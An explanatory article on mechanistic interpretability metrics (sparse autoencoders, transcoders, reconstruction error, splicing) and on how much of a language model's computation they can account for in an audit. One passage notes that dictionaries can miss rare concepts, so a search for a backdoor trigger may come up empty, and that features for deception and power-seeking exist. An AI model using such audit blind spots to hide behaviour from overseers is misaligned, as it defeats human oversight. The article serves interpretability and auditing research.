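# How much of a frontier AI model's computation interpretability methods can account for

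## What it means to account for a model's computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, step by step. The developers of a large language model write the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of internal numbers, and in almost all cases the developers do not know what procedure those numbers carry out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hold in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a person understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

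That is a demanding standard, and the figures researchers publish are narrower. They report the share of a model's internal activity that a tool can rebuild, the share of one answer that they can trace, or the share of internal units to which they can attach a meaning. These fractions have different denominators, so anyone auditing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) has to know the denominator of each.

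### One token's path through a transformer

A bank's automated assistant might receive the prompt "Income: 41,000. Postcode: ZX4. Loan decision:". A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It makes this prediction at the last token, the colon.

The model first looks up a list of numbers for the colon, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the colon's residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to. (An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far.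 Leaving out some rescaling, each layer adds to it twice:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x;\ \text{tokens so far}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from attention, which carries information from one token to another. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a value vector $v_j$ for every token $j$ up to the current token $i$, mixes these vectors into $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds a projection of the mixture to token $i$'s residual stream. The value vectors determine what information the head can move, and the weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, determine how much comes from each token. The head computes the weights separately, by comparing the current token's stream with the stream of each token $j$. At the colon, a head might put nearly all its weight on the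 postcode and copy what earlier layers wrote there into the colon's stream.

The MLP makes the second addition, processing each token position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream along its own direction. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

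After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the token's probability. If the logit for "refuse" is 2 higher than the logit for "approve", then "refuse" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "approve".

### Numbers without meanings

Anyone with a model's weights can read every number it computes, and can silence or stimulate any neuron to see what changes. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so this model computes 4 million neuron activations per token, and 4 billion for a prompt of a thousand tokens.

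A neuron has no fixed meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An auditor learns almost nothing from knowing that it fired with strength 3.1 on the colon, and the other four million values are no more informative.

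So researchers look for a better unit, the feature, which is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that they take to stand for one concept. A direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, and the feature's strength is how much of that combination the activation contains. No definition of what counts as a concept is fully satisfactory. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a model has discovered and humans have not. They use the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, and they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

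The same paper sets out the superposition hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference seldom does much harm if most features are absent from most tokens.

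*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours represented in two dimensions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the geometry for any three features. Each feature is represented by a vector of length 1 in a plane, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the activation's dot products with the three vectors are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which recovers the strengths of all three features exactly. If all three features are present with strength $t$, the vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when no feature is present and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features, provided the features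 rarely occur together.

It is less certain how far large models rely on superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks they trained on synthetic data, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons on their own are weak evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues show that two features at right angles to each other, and so with no overlap, will both activate the same two neurons if they lie 45 degrees off the neuron axes. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, and researchers were still disputing it in 2026.

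### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the hypothesis does hold, it suggests a way to get the features back. The argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is that superposition only pays when features are sparse, so there should be a set of directions from which a few at a time, added together, rebuild any given activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set. Given an activation $h$, it computes

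$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The encoder ($U$ and $b$) compares $h$ with one pattern per feature, and $\sigma$, a ReLU or similar function, sets most of the results to zero. This gives $z$, a list much longer than $h$ in which only a few entries, the active features, are nonzero. The decoder $D$ holds one direction per feature, multiplies each by its strength in $z$ and adds them up, with a constant $c$, to give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In the original recipe, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Later designs control sparsity in other ways, such as keeping a fixed number of features per token.

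Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used a dictionary of this kind to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The person training the dictionary chooses its size, so the size does not measure how many concepts the model has. For this reason Shi and colleagues call the entries of $z$ "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Most of the literature uses one word for both, which makes it easy to forget that they may not match.

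An SAE describes a state. On the loan prompt, it might list "form", "decision word comes next" and "adequate income" as active at the colon. It does not show how the MLP turned one state into the next, because features before and after the MLP are connected through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the connection changes from input to input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get round this by changing the training target and nothing else. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse list and decoder, but it receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output, so that the error term becomes $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Once it does, the influence of one feature on another is simple to compute. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to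 the input of a later feature $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and $e_j$ the encoder pattern of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the earlier feature has strength 2 and the dot product is 0.4, it contributes 0.8, and on another prompt where its strength is 5 it contributes 2. The catch is that every quantity in the formula belongs to the transcoder. The product describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it well.

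A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through many layers then needs only one feature, whereas per-layer transcoders might learn a separate feature for it at every layer.

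### Six things to divide by

Published measurements of how much of a model an interpretability tool explains use at least six different denominators.

| Denominator | What the fraction measures |
|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | How much of the internal state the copy rebuilds; the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the remainder |
| Prediction loss | How much of the model's skill at predicting text survives when the copy replaces the original |
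| Influence on one output | How much of the push towards one answer runs through features |
| Prompts | On what share of prompts researchers get an explanation that satisfies them |
| Neurons or features | What share of the units has a meaning that someone can state |
| Steps that decide a behaviour | How many of the steps that would change the behaviour, if changed, the explanation contains |

Shi and colleagues warn that the values for activation variance, influence and prompts are not interchangeable estimates of one unexplained fraction. The loan prompt shows how much these values can differ. All the numbers that follow are invented.

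Suppose the activation at the colon, minus the average activation, is the sum of four features at right angles to each other. Their squared lengths add up to 100: 60 for "form", 30 for "decision word comes next", 6 for "adequate income" and 4 for "poor postcode". The two largest features raise the logits of "approve" and "refuse" equally, so they don't affect the choice between the two words. The income feature shifts the difference between the logits by 1 towards "approve", and the postcode feature shifts it by 3 towards "refuse". The net shift of 2 gives "refuse" a probability of 88% if those are the only two possible words.

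Suppose an SAE learns the first three features but misses the postcode. It reconstructs 96 of the 100 units, so it scores 96% on variance for this token. Replacing the activation with this reconstruction shifts the balance to 1 unit in favour of approval, which lowers the probability of "refuse" to 27% and flips the decision. The pushes on the answer total 4 units in size, and the SAE captures 1 of them, so it accounts for 25% of the influence. The model would still refuse without the income feature but not without the postcode feature, so the postcode is the only step that decides the case, and the SAE scores zero on deciding steps because it misses it.

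Average prediction loss barely changes in this case. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "refuse", the reconstruction raises the loss at the colon from 0.13 to 1.31. If a token like this occurs once in 100,000 and the reconstruction does no harm elsewhere, the average loss rises by about 0.00001. If deleting the activation would raise the average loss by 5, the SAE prevents 99.9998% of that increase. It also scores 100% on named units, because all three of its features have clear labels. A count of failed prompts would include this one, but one failure in a thousand would hardly change the score.

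A method could just as well account for little of the variance but most of the influence. A probe, a detector that researchers train for one concept chosen in advance, might find only the postcode direction. It would then account for 4% of the variance, 75% of the influence and the one step that decides the answer. Squared error favors methods that capture large features, but a feature's size in the activation need not match its effect on the answer.

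### The order of an audit

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. Assessing how much of a network anyone can explain requires finer steps, each of which addresses a doubt left by the one before.

The auditor begins by rebuilding the activations and recording the error. A small error may still badly distort the model's output, as it did with the loan decision, so the auditor then substitutes the rebuilt activations for the originals and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. The reconstruction and substitution tests average over a large body of text, but an audit often concerns one answer. The auditor therefore traces that answer through an attribution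 graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, with error nodes for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can include the information that a head carried from the postcode to the colon, but not why the head attended to the postcode. The auditor has to explain that separately.

A complete trace can still be wrong about the model. Ameisen and colleagues correct their replacement model on a given prompt until its outputs match the original's exactly, but they note that the two may still use different mechanisms. To test this, they disturb both models at the same point and compare the downstream effects. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The lowest claim is that the activation contains information about the feature.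 The next four are that a decoder can read the feature accurately, that researchers have found its actual direction, that a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The highest, which resembles Ameisen and colleagues' test, is that the explanation predicts the results of changes it was never fitted to. Evidence for one level does not automatically support another, so even an excellent reconstruction establishes little about mechanism.

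After checking the mechanism, the auditor names the parts and counts how many of the neurons and features have a meaning that a person can state and test, because a faithful diagram of unnamed units explains little. Finally, the auditor judges relevance, which is whether the steps nobody has interpreted could change the behaviour under audit. For the loan prompt, the answer depends entirely on the 4% of the activation that the autoencoder left out.

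## Measuring how much of a model's internal state a sparse autoencoder recovers

The audit's first result, the reconstruction error, is a single percentage, but it depends on several choices that the auditor makes along the way.

### From a layer to a dictionary

An SAE describes activations at one place in the network, which the auditor has to choose. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose it because the stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute, and because they expected the middle layer to hold interesting, abstract features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual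 stream after the MLP has added to it.

The auditor then runs the model over a large body of text and stores the activation at the chosen place for every token. An SAE can only learn features that occur in this text. McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data. For the chat models, they continued training the SAEs on those models' replies to a collection of user prompts. They divided the activations at each place by a constant so that their mean squared length was 1. Without this step, the same sparsity penalty would be harsh in one layer and negligible in another, because raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers.

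Next comes the training itself. The original recipe penalises the total strength of the active features, but two newer designs control their number more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of the feature list $z$ and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets any value below it to zero, and minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $z$. Every active feature adds the same penalty $\lambda$, however strong it is. McDougall and colleagues mostly penalised the squared gap between $\|z\|_0$ and a target number instead, which let them choose the sparsity in advance. Their targets ran from 10 to 150 active features per token.

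Finally, the auditor runs the trained SAE on text that was not in the training set and computes two averages over its tokens:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect copy, 1 for an SAE that returns $\bar{h}$ for every token, and above 1 for an SAE that does worse than that. Many papers report $1 - \text{FVU}$ as variance explained. $L_0$ is the average number of features a person would have to read to follow the SAE's description of one token.

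FVU divides one average by another, so tokens whose activations are far from the mean count more than tokens near it. In some models, this weighting determines the score.

### What sparsity costs

A dictionary can trivially reach an FVU of zero by containing each coordinate axis of the activation space and its negative. Every activation is then an exact weighted sum of at most $n$ features, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, but those features only restate the raw numbers the auditor started with. A dictionary whose features are never active has the lowest possible $L_0$ but an FVU of 1. A useful SAE lies between these extremes, and the sparsity penalty determines where.

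The four features in the loan prompt were all at right angles and had squared strengths of 60, 30, 6 and 4, the smallest being the postcode. Activating a feature of strength $s$ lowers the squared error by $s^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if $s^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss is lowest when the first three features are active and the postcode is not. A TopK SAE with $k = 3$ would also leave out the postcode. Lowering $\lambda$ to 3 would activate the postcode, but it would also activate every other feature with a squared strength between 3 and 5, on every token, which would raise $L_0$.

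*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the average number of active features per token ($L_0$) for dozens of SAEs released by other groups. One set covers layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. With 16,384 features, FVU was 26.4% at an $L_0$ of 58 and 22.8% at an $L_0$ of 114. With 131,072 features, it was 17.3% at an $L_0$ of 49 and 14.7% at an $L_0$ of 89. Roughly doubling the number of active features reduced the error by about a seventh, while having eight times as many features in total reduced it by about a third, even with slightly fewer active.

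He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that sparsity had a limited effect on variance explained. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and compared targets of 80 and 160 active features in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. A larger dictionary did not help everywhere. At the attention output of layer 2, their SAEs with about 65,000 features explained relatively little variance at both sparsity levels. They suggest that the extra features there split existing concepts into finer, less useful pieces, but they did not test this.

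An FVU without its $L_0$ and dictionary size is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing two SAEs at different $L_0$ mostly compares their settings.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known figures come from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Until then, researchers had mostly applied the method to small models, and it was unclear whether it would work on a commercial one. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of 35% or less).

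Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was not active on any token in a sample of 10 million. By that test, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. This leaves roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live features. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

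The 65% is a share of the activation at one point in the network and does not cover the layers before and after. Outsiders cannot judge whether 34 million features is a lot for this model, because Anthropic did not publish the model's size. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no gold-standard test of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a stand-in. They found that it fell roughly as a power law as they used more computation.

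### Concepts too rare to learn

A dictionary can have a fairly low FVU and still lack a feature for a concept the model represents. Training lowers the average error over all tokens, so the benefit of a feature depends on how often its concept occurs as well as how strongly. If a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, and its direction is at right angles to the others, a feature for it lowers the average squared error by at most $p s^2$. If two concepts are equally strong but one is a thousand times rarer, a feature for the rarer one gives a thousandth of the benefit. When the number of features is limited, the rarest concepts are the most likely to lack one.

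*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that Templeton and colleagues looked at families of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that how often a concept occurred was a good predictor of whether an SAE had learned a feature for it.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) barely changes when a dictionary misses a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears in one token per million and, on that token, accounts for a tenth of the average per-token variance. Missing it adds 0.1 × 0.000001, or one ten-millionth, to the FVU. A dictionary that missed a thousand such concepts would have an FVU only 0.01 percentage points higher than one that had them all.

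Widening an SAE's dictionary increases its coverage, but by less than the number of added features suggests. Engels and colleagues cite work showing that larger SAEs gain some features for concepts the smaller SAE lacked and others that are finer-grained versions of features it already had. Only the features for new concepts extend coverage. The test for dead features can also mislead. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million, so a valid feature for it would probably count as dead.

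This limits what an auditor can conclude from a missing feature. If an auditor searches an SAE's dictionary for a rare trigger and finds nothing, the model may not represent the trigger, or the SAE may have had too few examples to learn it. Templeton and colleagues, who did find features related to backdoors in code, deception and power-seeking, cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features, since a model can have a concept of lying without lying.

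### Figures for newer models

Most later figures come from open models, because anyone can download and measure them. Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on 19 December. They cover every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the largest dictionaries have about a million features. Qwen Scope, released in 2026, provides similar dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models. He et al. trained their own dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters, but for the largest model they covered only the residual stream of layers 0 to 8.

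Delisle and Tan ran many of the released dictionaries on the same collection of Wikipedia text, so their figures are easier to compare with one another than figures from separate papers. The ranges below come from different layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings.

| Model and dictionaries | Features | Active per token | Variance explained | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | under 300 | at least 65% | Templeton and colleagues |
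| Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) | 32,768 or 131,072 | 29 to 35 | 58% to 68% | Delisle and Tan |
| Gemma 2 9B (Gemma Scope) | 16,384 or 131,072 | 35 to 127 | 71% to 85% | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen3 8B (Qwen Scope) | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 67% to 79%, leaving out 0.8% of tokens | Delisle and Tan |
| Gemma 3 1B (Gemma Scope 2) | 16,384 or 65,536 | 20 to 62 | 74% to 95% | Delisle and Tan |

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report similar figures in *SharedSAE*. They trained a separate SAE for each of four models with around a billion parameters, and these SAEs explained 81% to 87% of the variance, with an average of 83%. A single dictionary shared by all four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, still explained 80%.

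The higher percentages for small models do not mean that researchers understand them better than they understood Claude 3 Sonnet. In Gemma 3 1B alone, the percentage fell from 95% at layer 7, with 57 active features, to 74% at layer 22, with 24 active features. The 95% figure is also inflated.

Claude 3 Sonnet is the only model in the table that was in commercial production when researchers measured it, and it was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The others have between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, so none of these figures describes a frontier model of 2026. Researchers may also be giving larger models less attention than they once did. *Gemma Scope 2* covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that its team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

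### What the unexplained part consists of

An FVU of 20% or 30% could mean that the dictionary is too small, in which case a larger one would eventually close the gap, or that part of the activation is not a sparse sum of directions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already found a hint of the second possibility. As dictionaries grow, the error follows a power law plus a constant, so it levels off above zero. Engels and colleagues then investigated what the unexplained part contains.

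They ran released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Then they fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 activations to bring $Bh$ as close as possible to the SAE's error, $h - \hat{h}$, and tested it on another 97,000.

The error depends entirely on the activation, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could always reproduce it. The test is informative because $B$ is restricted to a linear map. If the SAE has missed features that are directions in the activation, the missing part is roughly a linear function of $h$, and $B$ can recover much of it. The rest of the error probably has some other origin.

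Across the SAEs, $B$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically around half. The error's squared length was easier to predict. In most layers, a linear function of the activation accounted for 80% to 95% of its variation, though it did much worse in the first and last few layers. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Shrinkage of the activation by the SAE doesn't fully explain why $B$ can predict the error. SAEs do systematically shrink the activation, by about 10% in the Gemma dictionaries, but if $B$ were only scaling it back up, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity with the activation close to 1. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5.

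To learn whether larger dictionaries remove the rest, they defined a second FVU that counts only what is left after both the SAE and the linear map:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h} - Bh\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

In the middle layers studied most closely, layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at fixed $L_0$. With invented numbers, an SAE might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, of which $B$ predicts half, so the nonlinear part is 10%. A much wider SAE might leave 15% unexplained, of which $B$ predicts a third. The linear part has then fallen from 10% to 5%, while the nonlinear part is still 10%.

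At four other layers, the nonlinear part did shrink somewhat in wider dictionaries, though Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. It also shrank when more features were active.

They then tested whether the two parts differ by training one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The first left 54% of its target unexplained and the second 59%, and descriptions of the first SAE's features were about 5 percentage points better at predicting when those features fire. Both differences suggest that the nonlinear part holds fewer undiscovered features, but they are small. The nonlinear part harms the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

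A better encoder reduced the error only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and, for each activation, searched step by step for a good combination of dictionary features instead of computing one in a single pass. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. Predicting the error from SAEs on the components that feed into the same layer worked somewhat better, but accounted for at most about 10% of the total.

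They extrapolate that some linear error and all of the nonlinear error would remain even with very large dictionaries, if the trends they saw in middle layers continue. This is quite uncertain, because the largest model they studied has 9 billion parameters and every dictionary they tested represents activations as a sparse sum of directions. Still, their results make it hard to assume that a larger dictionary would recover all of the missing 35% of Claude 3 Sonnet's activation.

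### One direction that dominates the score

Delisle and Tan found a different problem, which affects the percentage itself. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous activations in a few dimensions. These massive activations arise in early MLPs, and the tokens that have them serve as attention sinks, where attention heads can place their weight without moving much information. Because FVU measures squared distances, these tokens can account for nearly all of the variance.

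That variance lies mostly along one direction, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. Delisle and Tan split the FVU into a part along this direction and a part outside it:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

where $w$ is the direction's share of the variance. An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, since it is a single line and offers the largest reward. The first term is then close to zero, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$ is about $\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} / (1 - w)$.

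In Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the dominant direction holds 99.888% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the model's middle layer. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.037%, so the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance. The formula predicts that the FVU outside the dominant direction is larger by a factor of 1/0.00112, or about 893. Delisle and Tan measured a factor of 891.5, which means the SAEs missed about 33% (0.037% × 891.5) of the variance outside that direction.

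Their other SAEs show how badly this can distort a comparison between models:

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen dictionary is by far the best of the four by total FVU, but the worst outside the dominant direction. The Gemma dictionary is the worst by total FVU, but second best outside that direction. Delisle and Tan trained all of these SAEs on only 5 million tokens, and the SAEs were fairly small, with four features per activation dimension. The 33% is therefore not an estimate of what a larger dictionary trained on more tokens would miss.

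The SAE still outperformed a baseline. Delisle and Tan described each Qwen activation by its 64 largest components along the principal directions other than the dominant one, a method that needs no training beyond finding those directions. This left 47% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, compared with 32% for the SAE on the same data.

Part of the Qwen error came from the massive activations themselves. On those tokens, which were about 2% of the total, the SAE used some 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the dominant direction and had almost nothing left for the rest. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The error outside it fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. In the other models the gain was between 0.8% and 4.9% of the error, so for most of them the main benefit is an honest score rather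 than a much better dictionary. (Different training runs also rebuild the dominant direction from different features, which becomes a problem when an auditor checks mechanisms.)

### How far the problem reaches

Excluding the dominant direction raises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) much more for some released dictionaries than for others. For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside that direction was typically about 2.1 times the total FVU. They tested only the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, so the ratio may differ for the larger models. At layer 13 of that model, one dictionary's FVU rose from 12% to 27%. The typical ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but an individual layer can be well above it. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio was 1.56, and the FVU rose from 18% to 28%.

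Much of the variation comes from how each group prepared its data. OpenAI rescaled every token's activation to the same length before encoding it. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 with rescaling and 10.9 without it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations are mainly on the first token, and excluding it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, excluding the first token barely changes the share, which stays at 99.7%.

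Even the length of the text excerpts can change the score. Delisle and Tan ran one released SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and got a total FVU of 2.4% on excerpts of 128 tokens and 11.9% on excerpts of 2,049 tokens. The first token of an excerpt has a huge activation, and first tokens make up a larger share of short excerpts. Outside the dominant direction, the error was 19.4% for the short excerpts and 17.8% for the long ones, so the SAE's performance barely changed.

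After Delisle and Tan set aside the dominant direction, and removed the extreme tokens for Qwen Scope, the released dictionaries had much more similar results. They left between 11% and 44% of the remaining variance unexplained, depending on the model, layer and settings. Correcting Claude 3 Sonnet's figure in the same way would require knowing how much of its variance lies along its own dominant direction.

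A dictionary trained without extreme tokens can fail to reconstruct them. Qwen Scope left these tokens out of training without publishing the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the typical activation length, and each removed about 0.8% of tokens at the early and middle layers. With those tokens removed, a dictionary with 50 active features at layer 7 of Qwen3 8B had an FVU of 24%. On all tokens its FVU was 102%, slightly worse than if it had returned the average activation every time. The removed tokens carry the massive activations that attention heads use as sinks, and the dictionary does not represent them usefully.

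## Testing what the model loses when the interpretable copy replaces the original

A small reconstruction error can still change the model's answer, as the missing postcode did in the loan example. The auditor therefore puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much worse the predictions become.

### Splicing

In this test, which researchers call splicing, the model runs normally up to a chosen layer, where the auditor replaces each token's activation $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The remaining layers run on the altered activations, and the auditor compares the resulting predictions with the original model's on the same held-out text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

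The comparison gives two numbers. One is the rise in prediction loss. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities $p$ and the spliced model's probabilities $q$, summed over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

KL is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can hide a change in behaviour. In the loan example, splicing lowered the probability of "refuse" from 88% to 27%. If the next word in the test text is "refuse", the loss rises by about 1.2. If it is "approve", the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.31, and the spliced model scores better than the original even though its decision has flipped. KL is 0.83 in both cases, which makes it the better measure of whether a copy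 behaves like the original.

A lower reconstruction error usually means less damage to the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and kept the number of active features fixed, both KL and the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. The relationship did not hold in some other conditions, such as when they changed the number of active features in an SAE they had already trained.

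Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a case where FVU and KL rank methods in opposite orders. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, about 50 per token, and set the rest to zero. On its own, this pruned copy did badly, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL, which agreed with an earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that pruned neurons do worse than transcoders. When they trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output, its KL dropped below that of the transcoders, but its FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Adding further correction terms improved FVU but not KL.

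Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn reduces reconstruction error but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, because they trained the linear map partly on KL itself, whereas transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction. Still, the result replicated on other models, and it is hard to reconcile with using FVU as a proxy for what a model loses.

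### Loss recovered and its baseline

A rise of 0.5 in the loss means little to most readers, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{spliced}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after deleting the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than deletion scores 0%.

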